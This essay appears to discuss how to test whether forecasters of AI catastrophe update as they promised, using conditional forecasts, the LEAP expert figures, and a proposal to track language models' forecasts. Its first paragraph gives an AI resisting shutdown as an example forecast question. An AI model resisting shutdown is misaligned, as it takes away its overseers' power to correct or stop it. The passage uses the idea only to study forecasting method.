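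An event can also be milder than the one a person had imagined. Rosenberg and colleagues credit Alex Lawsen with pointing out that this could make two people seem to disagree. Asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a skeptic may picture a harmless case that only technically counts, while a worried participant pictures an AI resisting a powerful government, yet both might react the same way to the same event. Organisers could reduce this problem by describing a mild case and a severe one and asking for a forecast for each.

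Finally, A may decide that 30% was a mistake. That is reasonable if A has learned something about accidents in general, such as how quickly companies fix their systems after one. But a stubborn person would say the same thing, so the correction is more convincing if A makes it before the accident.

### Comparing promises with later beliefs

Some evidence on whether people update as they said they would comes from studies that weren't designed to test it. Some worried participants in the adversarial collaboration reacted more strongly to political attention to AI than their group had predicted, and two of McCaslin and colleagues' superforecasters had become more worried by 2024. The forecasts changed, but none of the cruxes had resolved by then, so we can't tell whether anyone updated on them as they had said they would.

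A single case can be more informative when the forecaster has written down their reasons. In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, partly because they didn't seem good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. He reversed this view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), after models began to solve important open problems in mathematics. The change followed from his original reason, as it should when a crux resolves. De Neufville has also worked with a company that builds AI forecasters, which may have influenced the change too.

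With more participants, organisers could separate the effect of a crux from the effect of other news. Suppose half of them say that an accident would raise their forecast by 10 points, and the other half say it wouldn't change theirs. The accident happens, but good news about monitoring lowers everyone's forecast by six points. If everyone reacts to the accident as they predicted, the first half will end up four points higher than before and the second half six points lower, so their changes will still differ by 10 points. If both halves fall by six points, the first half has failed to update on the accident. This comparison assumes that everyone reacts equally to the other news, which may not be true of skeptics and worried experts.

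LEAP has already collected promises of this sort. The table gives the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The overall figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| By | If AI progress is slow to 2030 | Overall | If AI progress is rapid to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
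| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, both rows would imply about a one-in-four chance of rapid progress, though the experts probably also put a lot of weight on something in between. If progress turns out to be rapid and there has been no catastrophe by the end of 2030, the experts' forecast for 2050 should then be about 4%, because one of the five percentage points was for a catastrophe before 2031. An analyst who expected 5% would wrongly conclude that the experts had reacted too little. If the experts still said 2%, they would need to explain why.

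Researchers could run a similar test on language models much sooner. The institute's new dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, tracks several models' forecasts of catastrophic risks almost in real time. The institute's staff could record the models' forecasts conditional on an event, then compare them with the models' forecasts after it happens. But they would have to keep using the same models, since a newer model's forecasts might differ for unrelated reasons.

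About a year earlier, according to Alexander, the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. It is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study the problem. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to measure how often an outcome follows a condition. This tests whether a conditional forecast is accurate, not whether the forecaster will adopt it once the condition is met. A forecaster could move to 30% as promised even if the right number was 12%.

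McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, once questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether the human participants update as they expected. Because experts tend to misremember their old forecasts, organisers should ask for new ones before showing participants how they said they would update.
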